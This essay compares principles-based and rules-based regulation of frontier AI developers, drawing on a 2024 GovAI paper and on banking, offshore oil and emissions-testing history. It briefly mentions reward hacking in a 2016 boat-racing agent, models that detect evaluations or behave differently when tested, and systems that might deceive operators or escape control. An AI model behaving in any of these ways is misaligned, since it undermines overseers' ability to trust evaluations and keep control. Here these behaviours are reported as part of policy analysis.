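# Principles-Based and Rules-Based Regulation of Frontier AI Developers

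## How rules and principles work, and what each costs

Frontier AI developers build general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. A government that wants these companies to keep the risk from their systems acceptable can tell them to make the systems safe and leave the method to them, or it can tell them which tests to run, when to run them and what to do about the results. *From Principles to Rules*, a July 2024 paper by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier, Leonie Koessler and Ben Garfinkel, examines how a government should choose. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, led the work, which was revised in August 2025 for an Oxford handbook. The paper recommends starting mostly with broad demands under close oversight and adding detail as understanding grows. How good that advice is depends heavily on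 the drawbacks of each kind of requirement, which legal scholars had been debating for decades before frontier AI existed.

### Two ways to write a requirement

A rule fixes in advance which specific act it demands or forbids. A principle states an aim or a quality and leaves the regulated firm to work out how to meet it. Schuett and colleagues take their illustration from driving: "do not exceed 70 miles per hour on a motorway" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle with the same purpose. An equivalent pair for AI would be "before release, test the system for dangerous capabilities using this protocol" and "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". (American legal writers usually call a principle a "standard", which is awkward in a field that also has technical standards.)

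Under a rule such as a speed limit of 70, the lawmaker decides in advance what counts as too fast, on the theory that the roads will be safe enough if drivers obey the limit. Drivers can tell beforehand whether a given speed is lawful, and a police officer with a speed camera can compare two numbers without judging whether 75 was dangerous that morning. Under a principle such as "drive at a reasonable speed", the driver decides how fast to go based on current conditions, such as fog and traffic. An official or a court later judges that choice case by case. This requires evidence about the conditions and leaves the official so much discretion that two careful officials could disagree about the same car.

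The same division holds for an AI developer. To write a good testing rule, the regulator has to know which test reveals the danger. If a developer passes that test and its system then helps someone do serious harm, much of the fault lies with the regulator for choosing the test. Under a principle such as "safe and secure", the developer has to work out what safety requires, and the regulator has to judge whether the developer's answer was good enough. The developer takes on part of the responsibility along with the decision. That seems right if the developer knows more than the regulator, although it can also lead each to blame the other when something goes wrong.

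### How a written rule drifts from its purpose

Nearly every rule relies on a proxy for its purpose. For example, authorities want to prevent dangerous driving, and they regulate speed because it is easy to measure. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock describe what happens when a proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrow the word "misspecification" from AI safety research, where it refers to a system that behaves differently from what its designers wanted, often because they gave it an easily measured substitute for the real goal. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The program steered the boat in circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, hitting other boats and occasionally catching fire. A law similarly has a purpose, a text, and the effects of that text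 once officials and courts apply it.

A proxy can cover too much or too little. An over-inclusive rule covers conduct that the lawmaker had no reason to regulate. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011 and defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without active human intervention. Commentators soon noticed that ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance met the definition. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another to avoid effectively banning most new models.

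An under-inclusive rule fails to cover things it should. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress put royalties on equipment that made digital copies of music, with the digital audio tape recorder in mind. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything on a computer hard drive. The recording industry later sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied its files from a hard drive. The appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device, while conceding that this reading would gut the Act. Winter and Bullock describe a painstaking framework built around a machine that hardly anyone bought, and the statute had lasted less than six years.

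Rules also become outdated even when the drafters got them right. In 1991 American export controls defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold of this kind could effectively restrict access to that much computing power. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

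Firms can also design products to fall just outside a precise rule. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. This was lawful, and the department took a year to issue a rule that covered the new chips.

Box-ticking is a failure in which people perform the required act but lose sight of the reason for it. Winter and Bullock give the example of American agencies, which often have a duty to review their old regulations to see whether they still work. Many agencies treat the review as a box to check.

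Winter and Bullock still do not think rules are a mistake. They prefer "no vehicles in the park", an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, to a ban on unreasonably annoying or endangering visitors, because the vehicle ban is easier to follow and enforce, with less room for error. They want lawmakers to use proxies sparingly, state each rule's purpose in the text so that courts can interpret the rule accordingly, and update rules quickly.

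### What a principle costs

A principle mostly avoids over- and under-inclusion because the aim itself is the test. But it gives up legal certainty, which is how well a firm can tell in advance whether its conduct is lawful. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows how serious that loss can be. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Read literally, that covers sharing a password with a partner or looking at social media at work against company policy. Prosecutors brought charges over breaches of website terms and workplace rules before the courts settled on narrower meanings. Winter and Bullock treat the Act as a badly chosen proxy, which is fair, but its wording is so open that it also had the main drawback of a principle, in that some people learned what it prohibited only when they were prosecuted.

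Principles also cost more to enforce. The Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of American antitrust law, declares illegal any contract or combination "in restraint of trade". Winter and Bullock consider it a success because it states a purpose directly. It also contains no threshold that advances in engineering could make obsolete. But the courts have had to decide which agreements restrain trade one dispute at a time, often with economists on both sides.

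The effect of a principle also depends on the company's attitude to risk. A cautious company facing a vague duty may do more than the lawmaker wanted, and a bold one may do less. But a principle gives companies some reason to invent better safeguards, which a rule requiring a specific existing safeguard does not.

### Kaplow's arithmetic

*Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), is the best-known attempt to weigh these costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to investigate and settle their content beforehand. Principles tend to cost more to use, because people have to interpret them when deciding how to act, and an adjudicator has to interpret them again afterwards. The lawmaker pays for drafting once, while the cost of use recurs with every case. So, other things being equal, the more often a law will be applied, the more likely a rule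 is to be cheaper than a principle.

As an invented example, suppose a rule costs 10 to draft and 0.1 per application, while a principle costs 2 to draft and 0.5 per application. After *n* cases, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1*n* and the principle 2 + 0.5*n*. These totals are equal when 0.4*n* = 8, or *n* = 20, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. Motorway driving passes 20 cases in the first minute, so a speed limit costs far less than a principle would.

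If five frontier AI developers each release two systems a year, and each release is one case, there are ten cases a year.

| Situation (invented figures) | Cases | Times the rule is drafted | Cost of rule | Cost of principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Two years, rule unchanged | 20 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Four years, rule unchanged | 40 | 1 | 14 | 22 |
| Four years, new rule every year | 40 | 4 | 44 | 22 |

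The small number of developers only delays the point at which the rule's savings cover its drafting cost. Redrafting is a bigger problem. If the principle can stay as it is while the rule needs replacing, each new version of the rule adds another 10 in drafting costs and saves 0.4 per case. Recovering that takes 25 cases, or two and a half years at ten cases a year. A rule that has to be replaced every year therefore never recovers its drafting costs, however long the regime lasts.

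The result is sensitive to the inputs, and the least certain one is the cost of applying a principle. Judging whether a frontier system is "safe and secure" could take a team of specialists months. If that costs 5 per case instead of 0.5, the unchanged rule is cheaper from the second case on. The number of cases is also debatable, since a developer makes many safety decisions between releases and a vague duty applies to all of them. However, a regulator that publishes its early decisions makes later ones cheaper, because firms can read them almost as they would read a rule. The arithmetic also leaves out harm. If a wrong requirement could contribute to a catastrophe, which form is more likely to produce safe conduct matters much more than drafting costs.

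Kaplow argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they plan to do, their behaviour is more likely to reflect the law's content than it is under a principle that gets its content only after they act. For AI, this is a serious point in favour of rules, at least where the lawmaker knows what to put in them. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how complex it is. A rule can be one line long, and a principle can come with a dozen factors to weigh, so a longer text is not necessarily more specific.

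### Why frontier AI makes the choice hard

On this reckoning, principles suit frontier AI because there are few firms, the technology changes fast, and developers hold much of the relevant expertise. A regulator that does not know which safeguards work will struggle to write rules requiring them. But the same lack of knowledge makes principles hard to enforce. Somebody has to judge whether a developer's own answer was adequate, and the people best placed to judge work for companies under commercial pressure to spend too little on safety. With only a handful of firms, the regulator is also likely to treat their current practice as evidence of what is reasonable, which gives each firm some reason not to raise its standards.

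The obvious proxies for a rule are also weak. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting duties for AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Winter and Bullock accept that some such threshold was almost certainly necessary, but they expect any such threshold to become outdated, as the supercomputer controls did, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5. As costs fall, developers can train capable models without reaching a fixed threshold, and more developers can afford to exceed it.

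*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic difficulty than falling costs. A general-purpose model has no single task, so the features common to all its uses tend to be technical ones, such as size and computing power, which are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm. The lack of a single task also makes testing harder. An evaluator can test a tool built for one kind of prediction on held-back cases with known outcomes and count the errors. A general-purpose model has no single kind of prediction to check this way, and its benchmark scores are often only tenuously related to its performance in real work. The paper concludes that regulators should target uses and impacts instead of models. That approach suits hiring or lending better than the theft of a model, where there is no lawful use to regulate,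 but the paper's criticism of model-level proxies applies in both cases.

Writing a particular test into law could also make the test less useful. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that metrics degrade once developers optimise for them, and that development pipelines are already organised around benchmarks and safety audits. Models can also detect the purpose of an evaluation, which makes a passing result harder to trust. The standard response is to build a better test or tighten the protocol, but a regulator that had written the old test into a rule would have to redraft the rule each time.

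### A scale, and a separate choice for each requirement

Requirements vary in specificity, meaning how fully they determine the conduct they demand, so the choice between rules and principles is less stark than the two definitions suggest. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" specifies almost nothing about what a developer must do. A requirement to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it specifies an act and a deadline but leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Adding a protocol that lists the tests, the conditions for running them and the passing score leaves very little to interpret.

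Lawmakers can also choose a different point on that scale for each requirement. A statute could set a specific rule that developers report the theft of a model within 72 hours, since reporting is simple and hardly varies between companies. It could also require them to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable, and leave that as a broad principle because nobody yet knows how to reduce it to a checklist. Calling a regime principles-based or rules-based describes where most of its requirements lie, and may not accurately describe a particular one.

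## How the 2024 proposal decides how specific a requirement should be

A lawmaker can choose how specific to make each requirement, and Schuett and colleagues propose eight questions to guide that choice. The answers to four limit how specific the requirement should be, and the answers to the other four determine who should write the detail.

Three kinds of body could write a requirement. A legislature passes legislation, an executive agency issues regulation that adds detail to the legislation, and a standard-setting body publishes voluntary standards. (The EU's AI Act is legislation in this sense, although it is formally titled a Regulation.) Standard-setting bodies can be private, such as the International Organization for Standardization, or public, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Following their standards can have legal effects. In the EU, the law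 presumes that a firm complies if it follows a standard from an officially appointed body.

Each level adds detail to the one above it, so a standard is almost always more specific than the corresponding statute. The agency's regulations are already fairly specific under rules-based regulation, but they stay abstract under principles-based regulation, where even the voluntary standards add only a little detail.

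### Four questions that limit specificity

Under the proposal, the lawmaker first considers how well experts understand the risk, including whether they can trace the events that would lead to harm, whether they agree, and how fast the risk is changing. The lawmaker then considers whether it is clear what conduct would reduce the risk, which depends on whether best practices exist and how much the right conduct varies between firms and settings. If the risk is poorly understood or the right conduct is unclear, a specific rule will often be ineffective or more burdensome than necessary.

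The lawmaker also considers how much legal certainty matters. The more it matters, the more specific the requirement should generally be, although a long list of technical rules can be harder to comply with than a plain principle. Finally, the lawmaker considers whether firms' incentives already fit the law's aim. If they do, firms will probably interpret a loose requirement sensibly. If not, the lawmaker should either prescribe the conduct or watch closely how firms apply the principle.

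Treating all four considerations as limits on specificity is a little odd. Ignorance does limit it, but a need for legal certainty, or distrust of the firms, is a reason to add detail. The method has no weights for when these considerations conflict, as they do for frontier AI. In practice, Schuett and colleagues decide mostly based on the questions about knowledge.

### Four questions about who writes the detail

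Whoever writes the detail should have the expertise and information to get it right, or be able to acquire them. They should also be able to update it as often as necessary. Legislatures are usually the slowest to make updates, but a standards body that needs consensus among many participants can be slow too.

The choice also depends on each body's incentives. If an agency cares only about avoiding accidents and not about slowing innovation, the lawmaker may prefer to leave more to a standards body. If industry dominates the standards body, the agency should keep more of the work. Finally, the choice depends on whether the higher body can oversee the lower one. An agency should hesitate to delegate a task to a body with an opaque process if the agency cannot take the task back. It can keep some control by reserving the power to decide whether following a standard counts as complying with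 the law.

Most of these eight questions come from general writing on regulation, including Decker's *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (2018), a study for the UK's business department that was complete by 2015. None of the questions is specific to AI, so the result depends on what the person answering them believes about AI.

### Model evaluations and information reporting

The test cases are nine safety practices from the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before the first AI Safety Summit. The government said that it was not mandating any of them and that some might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable. Schuett and colleagues treat each one as if it were about to become law. They do not answer all eight questions separately for every practice, but they give enough reasons across the paper to work through two cases.

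The first is model evaluation, which means testing what a system can do, including anything dangerous. A system might help someone make biological weapons, deceive its operators, or copy itself to escape control. Experts understand these risks poorly, and training can produce dangerous capabilities that no one intended or predicted.

It is also unclear what good testing looks like. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts that Schuett and colleagues cite, 98% agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities. But there were no best practices for these tests, and their paper describes the field as more art than science. It is especially hard to elicit everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools, changing the prompt or training it further, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. The UK government wanted developers to define risk thresholds precisely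 enough for different observers to agree on whether a system had crossed one, but conceded that no set of predefined tests was likely to detect every risk reliably.

Both questions about knowledge favour an abstract requirement. Legal certainty favours a specific one, but only weakly, because the few companies affected can tolerate some doubt. Incentives favour a specific one more strongly, since a company that wants to release a model has little reason to search for evidence against doing so. The paper does not mention this problem when it discusses evaluations. Its general answer to bad incentives is close oversight, which would not specify which test a company must use.

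Companies have more of the expertise needed to write the detail. They employ much of the top technical talent and know which elicitation techniques work on their own models, and the best technique can differ a lot between models. Anyone else would have trouble keeping the detail up to date, because the science could overtake a protocol soon after a standards body had agreed on it. Companies' incentives are a reason to doubt tests they write for themselves, but an agency could accept this arrangement if it can inspect the results and object to them.

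The requirement is therefore abstract at all three levels. A statute might say only that companies must use adequate methods to test their systems. A slightly more specific statute could name the types of capability to test, call for independent testers, and require that the results inform release decisions. Schuett and colleagues would keep even NIST's voluntary guidance on evaluations abstract.

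Information reporting, the second case, means telling governments or the public about a system, its safeguards, or incidents involving it. The underlying risks are the same and no better understood, but a regulator can ask for information about a risk without understanding it. It is also fairly clear what companies should do. Governments know roughly which categories of information to request, and many companies already publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model. Legal certainty is easy to provide, because a company can readily check whether it has answered a list of questions. Detailed requirements also help because companies want to protect their intellectual property and may disclose as little as a vague duty allows.

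Agencies are well placed to write the list of what companies must report. They routinely collect information from companies, they can usually revise a form faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and industry has less influence over them than over standards bodies. Agencies have little need to delegate this work, so the question of how to oversee a lower body hardly arises. Reporting requirements would therefore be quite specific, with the agency writing the details after hearing from companies and civil society.

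### The other seven practices

One of the remaining practices is adopting a safety framework, a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, including when it would pause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt one. Schuett and colleagues think legislation could be at least as specific as those promises.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason | Who should write the detail |
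|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Rather abstract | Experts disagree widely on which safeguards suit which capabilities | Companies, with regulators overseeing their policies |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In the middle | Good controls depend on the setting, but security experts know a lot | Agencies and standards bodies, with help from the national security community |
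| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Software companies have established norms, but it is often unclear how to fix a model | Agencies for software flaws; more for standards bodies and companies on model flaws |
| Labels on AI-generated material | Rather specific where existing standards fit, otherwise somewhat abstract | Other fields have standards to adapt, but watermarks are still unreliable | Standards bodies, with companies contributing expertise under oversight |
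| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract, with more detail on access for outside researchers | Experts disagree on priorities and methods | Government institutes for broad areas, researchers for methods, standards bodies for access |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques keep changing | Standards bodies for objectives, companies for methods |
| Controls on training data | Quite abstract | Nobody knows the full range of risks a dataset can pose | Companies, with standards bodies recommending some practices |

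Schuett and colleagues call their framework "a rather coarse tool" and say they are substantially uncertain about many of the placements. Their caution seems justified, because the scale has no units and they do not use it entirely consistently. Their example of a rule is a requirement to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before release. Later, they rate a requirement that names evaluations and outlines a testing regime as only slightly more specific than the most abstract version. Both descriptions are defensible, so two lawmakers could agree on all the facts about evaluations and still disagree about whether they had written a rule.

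The UK practices are already fairly specific, so the proposal describes them as abstractly as possible to avoid a bias towards rules. Even so, starting from a list of practices effectively excludes a regime that requires developers to be safe without naming any practices.

### The three recommendations

From these cases, Schuett and colleagues conclude that policymakers should initially require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. A few requirements, such as the categories of information to report, can be rules from the beginning. Most others should stay abstract at first, including in voluntary standards.

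Under the proposal, policymakers would also ensure that regulators and independent third parties oversee developers closely. Regulators would need powers to demand information and investigate, and enough discretion to correct practices that violate the principles. One option is to require a safety case before each deployment of a new frontier system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The paper also suggests that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices. Third parties would test systems for dangerous capabilities and check whether companies had followed their own safety policies.

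The remaining recommendation is to build regulatory capacity urgently, so that officials can judge whether a safety case or safety framework is good enough, eventually without outside help. These recommendations apply only to frontier developers, and the great majority of AI systems would face lighter requirements.

The second recommendation gives officials a lot of power. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article on GovAI's website, argues that this is justified only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. The article concludes that frontier AI warrants supervision. But whether supervision could work depends on the regulator having capable staff, so the case for close oversight depends on the third recommendation succeeding.

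### The seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues set out the assumptions behind their advice, which makes it much easier to test:

- A: Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly. This supports adaptable requirements, safeguards that depend on the results of risk assessments, and discretion for regulators.
- B: Many safety practices are still new. This supports holding off on prescribing particular ones, which might fail to reduce risk and also curtail good uses of AI.
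- C: Developers are best placed to invent better practices, because they have leading researchers, money and full access to their models. This supports leaving the method to them, so that they have a reason to keep improving it.
- D: Developers' incentives do not match the public interest. This supports close oversight.
- E: Regulators have limited expertise and information. This supports making developers find adequate safeguards, while giving regulators ways to learn from them.
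- F: Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at setting detailed rules. This supports the claim that a principles-based regime is workable.
- G: Developers can cope with legal uncertainty, since there are only a handful of them and they are worth billions. This answers the main objection to vague duties.

### Where the reasoning is weak

The 2024 proposal concedes that misaligned incentives could favour rules, because companies cannot be trusted to interpret a principle honestly, or principles, because companies would game the rules. Misaligned incentives are therefore a reason for oversight, but they give little guidance on how specific a requirement should be. If the oversight turns out to be weak, though, a rule would at least get companies to do the specific thing it requires.

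Schuett and colleagues give very little support for their more important claim, that it is "significantly easier" to assess safety practices than to specify them. They offer no study or example comparing the two. They say regulators have, or soon will have, some of the necessary expertise and can ask independent experts for the rest.

This argument has some merit, because a reviewer can find a hole in a safety case without being able to write a better one, and only has to judge the system at hand, while a rule has to work for every developer. But the argument about evaluations supports the opposite conclusion. If a developer reports that its model could not help with a biological weapon, the regulator needs to know whether better elicitation would have given a different answer. The paper describes developers' employees as "uniquely positioned" to elicit what their models can do. That is a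 good reason not to let officials write the test, but also a reason to doubt that they can tell when a company has tested badly. Independent experts may not settle the matter either, because they disagree widely about which safeguards are adequate.

A safety case could partly get around this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator that cannot tell whether a system is safe could refuse to let the company deploy it. The regulator would need the power to refuse and the willingness to use it against a large company, and refusals would delay some safe systems. The paper proposes that regulators be able to correct bad practices but takes no position on licensing, fines or other means of enforcement, so it is unclear how much of this burden developers would bear.

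The proposal is also vague about when to move from principles to rules. The move is supposed to happen as best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity, but the proposal includes no timetable or measure of either condition, and it assigns no body the duty to decide when to make the change. Frontier AI, by definition, also keeps changing. Experts could work out good practices for one generation of systems just as developers release another with new risks, in which case the principles-based stage might never end. A statute could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to review each principle on a fixed schedule and explain publicly why it had not yet written a rule. There is also a gap at the start, because a legislature can pass a broad duty before an agency has hired anyone able to judge compliance.

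### When rules would be better

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-based approach might be preferable if any of their assumptions is open to dispute. They give three conditions that would favour it: adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can turn them into requirements; others, such as academics, can innovate on safety about as well as developers can; and legal certainty is a key policy goal. Their examples of rules are a list of permitted training procedures, a list of prohibited model capabilities, and a cap on the computing power used for training.

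The computing cap fits these conditions poorly. A lawmaker does not need to know which safeguards work in order to limit training, and might want a limit because nobody knows. Such a rule could be very burdensome, and more so than necessary, as the paper says of specific rules for poorly understood risks generally. Still, ignorance about safeguards is a stronger argument against rules that prescribe them than against blunt rules that restrict the activity. Whether to adopt a blunt rule depends on how much progress a government would give up for a margin of safety.

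According to the 2024 proposal, the conditions for preferring rules did not hold when it was written. Despite the 2025 revision, its description of the field mostly dates from mid-2024. It lists GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as the current frontier, and discusses the reporting duties in the 2023 executive order as if they were still in force. Its assumptions that risks are poorly understood and safety practices are immature are therefore judgements about that period, and a lawmaker using the framework later would have to answer its questions again.

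## What happened when other industries tried principles and rules

The 2024 proposal rests partly on general claims about regulation, such as that officials can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules for them. Governments have used both principles and rules for decades to regulate banks, oil platforms, reactors and medicines. This history is the best evidence available on how the two approaches perform once officials have to enforce them, although none of it was a controlled experiment and each industry differs from frontier AI in ways that limit the comparison.

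### Oversight: Northern Rock

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance until 2013, was the best-known champion of principles-based regulation. Its handbook had eleven broad Principles for Businesses, with several thousand pages of more detailed rules beneath them. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, by the legal scholar Julia Black (2010), lists the FSA's reasons for favouring principles, which were much the same as those Schuett and colleagues give for AI. The FSA could also point out that detailed rules had failed to stop firms mis-selling financial products.

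Northern Rock was the UK's fifth-largest mortgage provider by 2007, with assets of more than £100 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). Savers' deposits could not fund its growth, so it borrowed heavily from financial markets. When those markets seized up in August 2007, the bank had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support. The news set off the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* mainly blamed the directors for a "reckless business model", but also concluded that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty.

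The FSA's internal auditors then reviewed its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007, and *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reported some of their figures. Supervisors were supposed to be in "close and continuous" contact with the bank, but they held only eight such meetings in that time, five of them on a single day. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 over a comparable period. Until February 2007, FSA teams that mainly dealt with insurers supervised the bank. Supervisors did not have to give the FSA's risk panels any developed financial analysis, so the panels could not see how much more the bank relied on market borrowing than its rivals did. In early 2006, one panel extended the gap between the bank's major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reported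 that only three of the FSA's more than 2,000 staff worked permanently on the bank.

The auditors blamed the way staff had applied the FSA's approach, not the approach itself. They found that the supervision of Northern Rock was much worse than usual for a firm of its importance, and the FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision* records that the board also said acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. That may be true, but it weakens the defence of the approach, because if proper supervision might not have saved the bank, the approach itself could have been flawed.

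Later failures support that suspicion. HBOS, a much larger bank, needed a rescue in 2008. Lord Turner, the FSA's chairman, told MPs that its supervision of HBOS was a competent execution of a mistaken philosophy (House of Commons Treasury Committee, *Banking Crisis*, 2009). The FSA had believed that markets would correct themselves and that managers were best placed to handle their own risks. Its supervisors therefore checked that a bank had the right systems and reporting lines but left its strategy alone. Politicians encouraged this because they did not want London to lose business to New York.

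Writing requirements as principles doesn't make any of this inevitable, though. Black separates what a rulebook looks like from how officials use it, and her best evidence comes from another part of the FSA. While some FSA staff were neglecting Northern Rock, others were very intrusively enforcing the principle that firms must treat customers fairly. They set six outcomes and made firms produce evidence that they were delivering them, including by sending mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. Black concludes that the FSA's problem was arguably that it was "not principles based enough". Her example shows that a regulator can enforce a principle aggressively, but it is weaker evidence that the same effort would have saved a bank, since the FSA never tried it on banks' funding.

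On balance, the Northern Rock case was mainly a failure of enforcement, made worse by a belief that managers could be trusted. One of the eleven principles required firms to maintain adequate financial resources, but supervisors did not press the bank on what would happen if its lenders stopped lending.

Black also argues that principles-based regulation depends on extensive trust between regulators and firms, and that the crisis destroyed that trust. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". This raises a difficulty for the 2024 proposal, in which Schuett and colleagues recommend principles for AI developers while assuming that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. Black also cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who thinks officials can negotiate over principles with firms that are well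 informed and well intentioned, but need clear rules for firms that are neither. Frontier AI developers are well informed but under commercial pressure, so they fit neither group.

The FSA's response to the crisis suggests that a regulator can keep principles while trusting firms less, if it checks them more. It kept its eleven principles, hired 30% more supervisory staff, and interviewed 332 candidates for senior jobs at financial firms, rejecting 25. The MPs instead wanted banks' capital requirements to rest as far as possible on simple rules, with less room for supervisors' judgement. They also thought the elaborate international capital rules had failed, so they preferred simple rules to both detailed rules and discretion.

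An AI regulator would have an advantage over the FSA because it would supervise only a handful of developers. It should be able to meet each of them more often than the FSA met Northern Rock, which was eight times in 31 months. But bank supervisors could have seen Northern Rock's dependence on market borrowing in its accounts, and no comparable document shows what an AI system might do. The government was also able to stop the run on Northern Rock by guaranteeing deposits, and it nationalised the bank in February 2008. It might have no similar remedy after a catastrophe involving AI.

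Britain has since returned to principles for how financial firms treat their customers, although a separate regulator now supervises the soundness of banks. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, introduced a Consumer Duty that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA is now removing or simplifying detailed rules in light of the Duty. In March 2026, it proposed relying more on the Duty and less on prescriptive requirements in its rules on pensions and investment advice, according to the National Law Review. The FCA's *Consumer Duty requirements review*, updated in June 2026, lists further changes due by the end of the year. One aim of the changes is to support economic growth. The FCA has also been working on wholesale firms' complaints about the Duty at the Chancellor's request, so a principles-based regulator still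 faces political pressure to be lenient with firms.

New Zealand's 1991 Building Act introduced a code that said what a building had to achieve, such as keeping out water, instead of how to build it, but councils and private certifiers checked the work poorly. In 2009 the consultancy PwC estimated that about 42,000 homes leaked and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. The comparison with AI is loose because the code applied to thousands of small builders with little expertise. However, AI developers could also exploit weak outside checkers.

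### Judging instead of prescribing: Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, a gas explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, started a disaster that killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had replaced a pump's safety valve with a cover that was not gas-tight, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the platform's system of written work permits, which should have prevented the mistake, had broken down. Government inspectors had visited weeks earlier and had not noticed the problem. Cullen considered their inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

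Cullen also thought that many offshore regulations imposed particular solutions when they should have set objectives, and that new technology had made some of them outdated. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. It moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In 1993 it began to require a safety case for every installation, and over the next few years it replaced many of the older prescriptive rules with regulations that set goals.

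To prepare a safety case, an operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident on its platform and estimates how likely and severe each accident would be. It must then show that its precautions make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, this means taking every further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator also explains how it manages safety, audits itself and would evacuate the platform.

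HSE specialists assess this argument against published criteria, question the operator and ask for changes. (Since 2015, HSE has shared the work with an environmental regulator.) The platform cannot operate until they accept the case. The operator then commits an offence if it does not follow the procedures described in the case, and inspectors visit to check. An independent verifier examines the equipment that safety depends on, and the operator must review the whole case at least every five years.

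Britain has not had another offshore disaster on this scale. In 2008–09, HSE counted 61 major or significant oil and gas leaks, the fewest since it took over, but the count rose to 85 the following year. HSE also inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found serious maintenance problems on platforms whose safety cases it had already accepted.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from safety cases, because Britain got a new regulator at about the same time. Some of the improvement may have come from a rule. Gas from connected pipelines had fed the fire on Piper Alpha, and in 1989, before Cullen reported, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to such pipelines, which officials could do without a general theory of platform safety.

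Safety cases can also fail badly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper that there was little evidence that they work, and that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

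The offshore record gives moderate support to the claim that judging is easier than prescribing. HSE has assessed safety cases for very different platforms without designing each one's safeguards. But its assessors can check an operator's calculations against well-established physics and a long record of accidents, and they can keep a platform closed. AI regulators would have much less science to check a developer's argument against. An AI system can also become more capable after its assessment if someone gives it better tools, whereas a platform changes slowly. Poor oversight seems to have been a bigger problem than the wording of the requirements, since the inspectors' failure on Piper Alpha looks a lot like the FSA's failure at Northern Rock, even though the offshore regime relied heavily on prescription and the FSA's on principles.

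Prescribing a test can go wrong even when the harm is easy to measure. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and fully control their emissions only during that test. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million cars had the software. Schuett and colleagues cite this as a stark example of gaming. But researchers could expose it by measuring emissions on the road, and officials could punish it under a broader American ban on devices that defeat emissions controls. There is no equally simple check for AI, and a model might behave differently under evaluation even if nobody programmed it to.

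### From rules towards principles: American reactors

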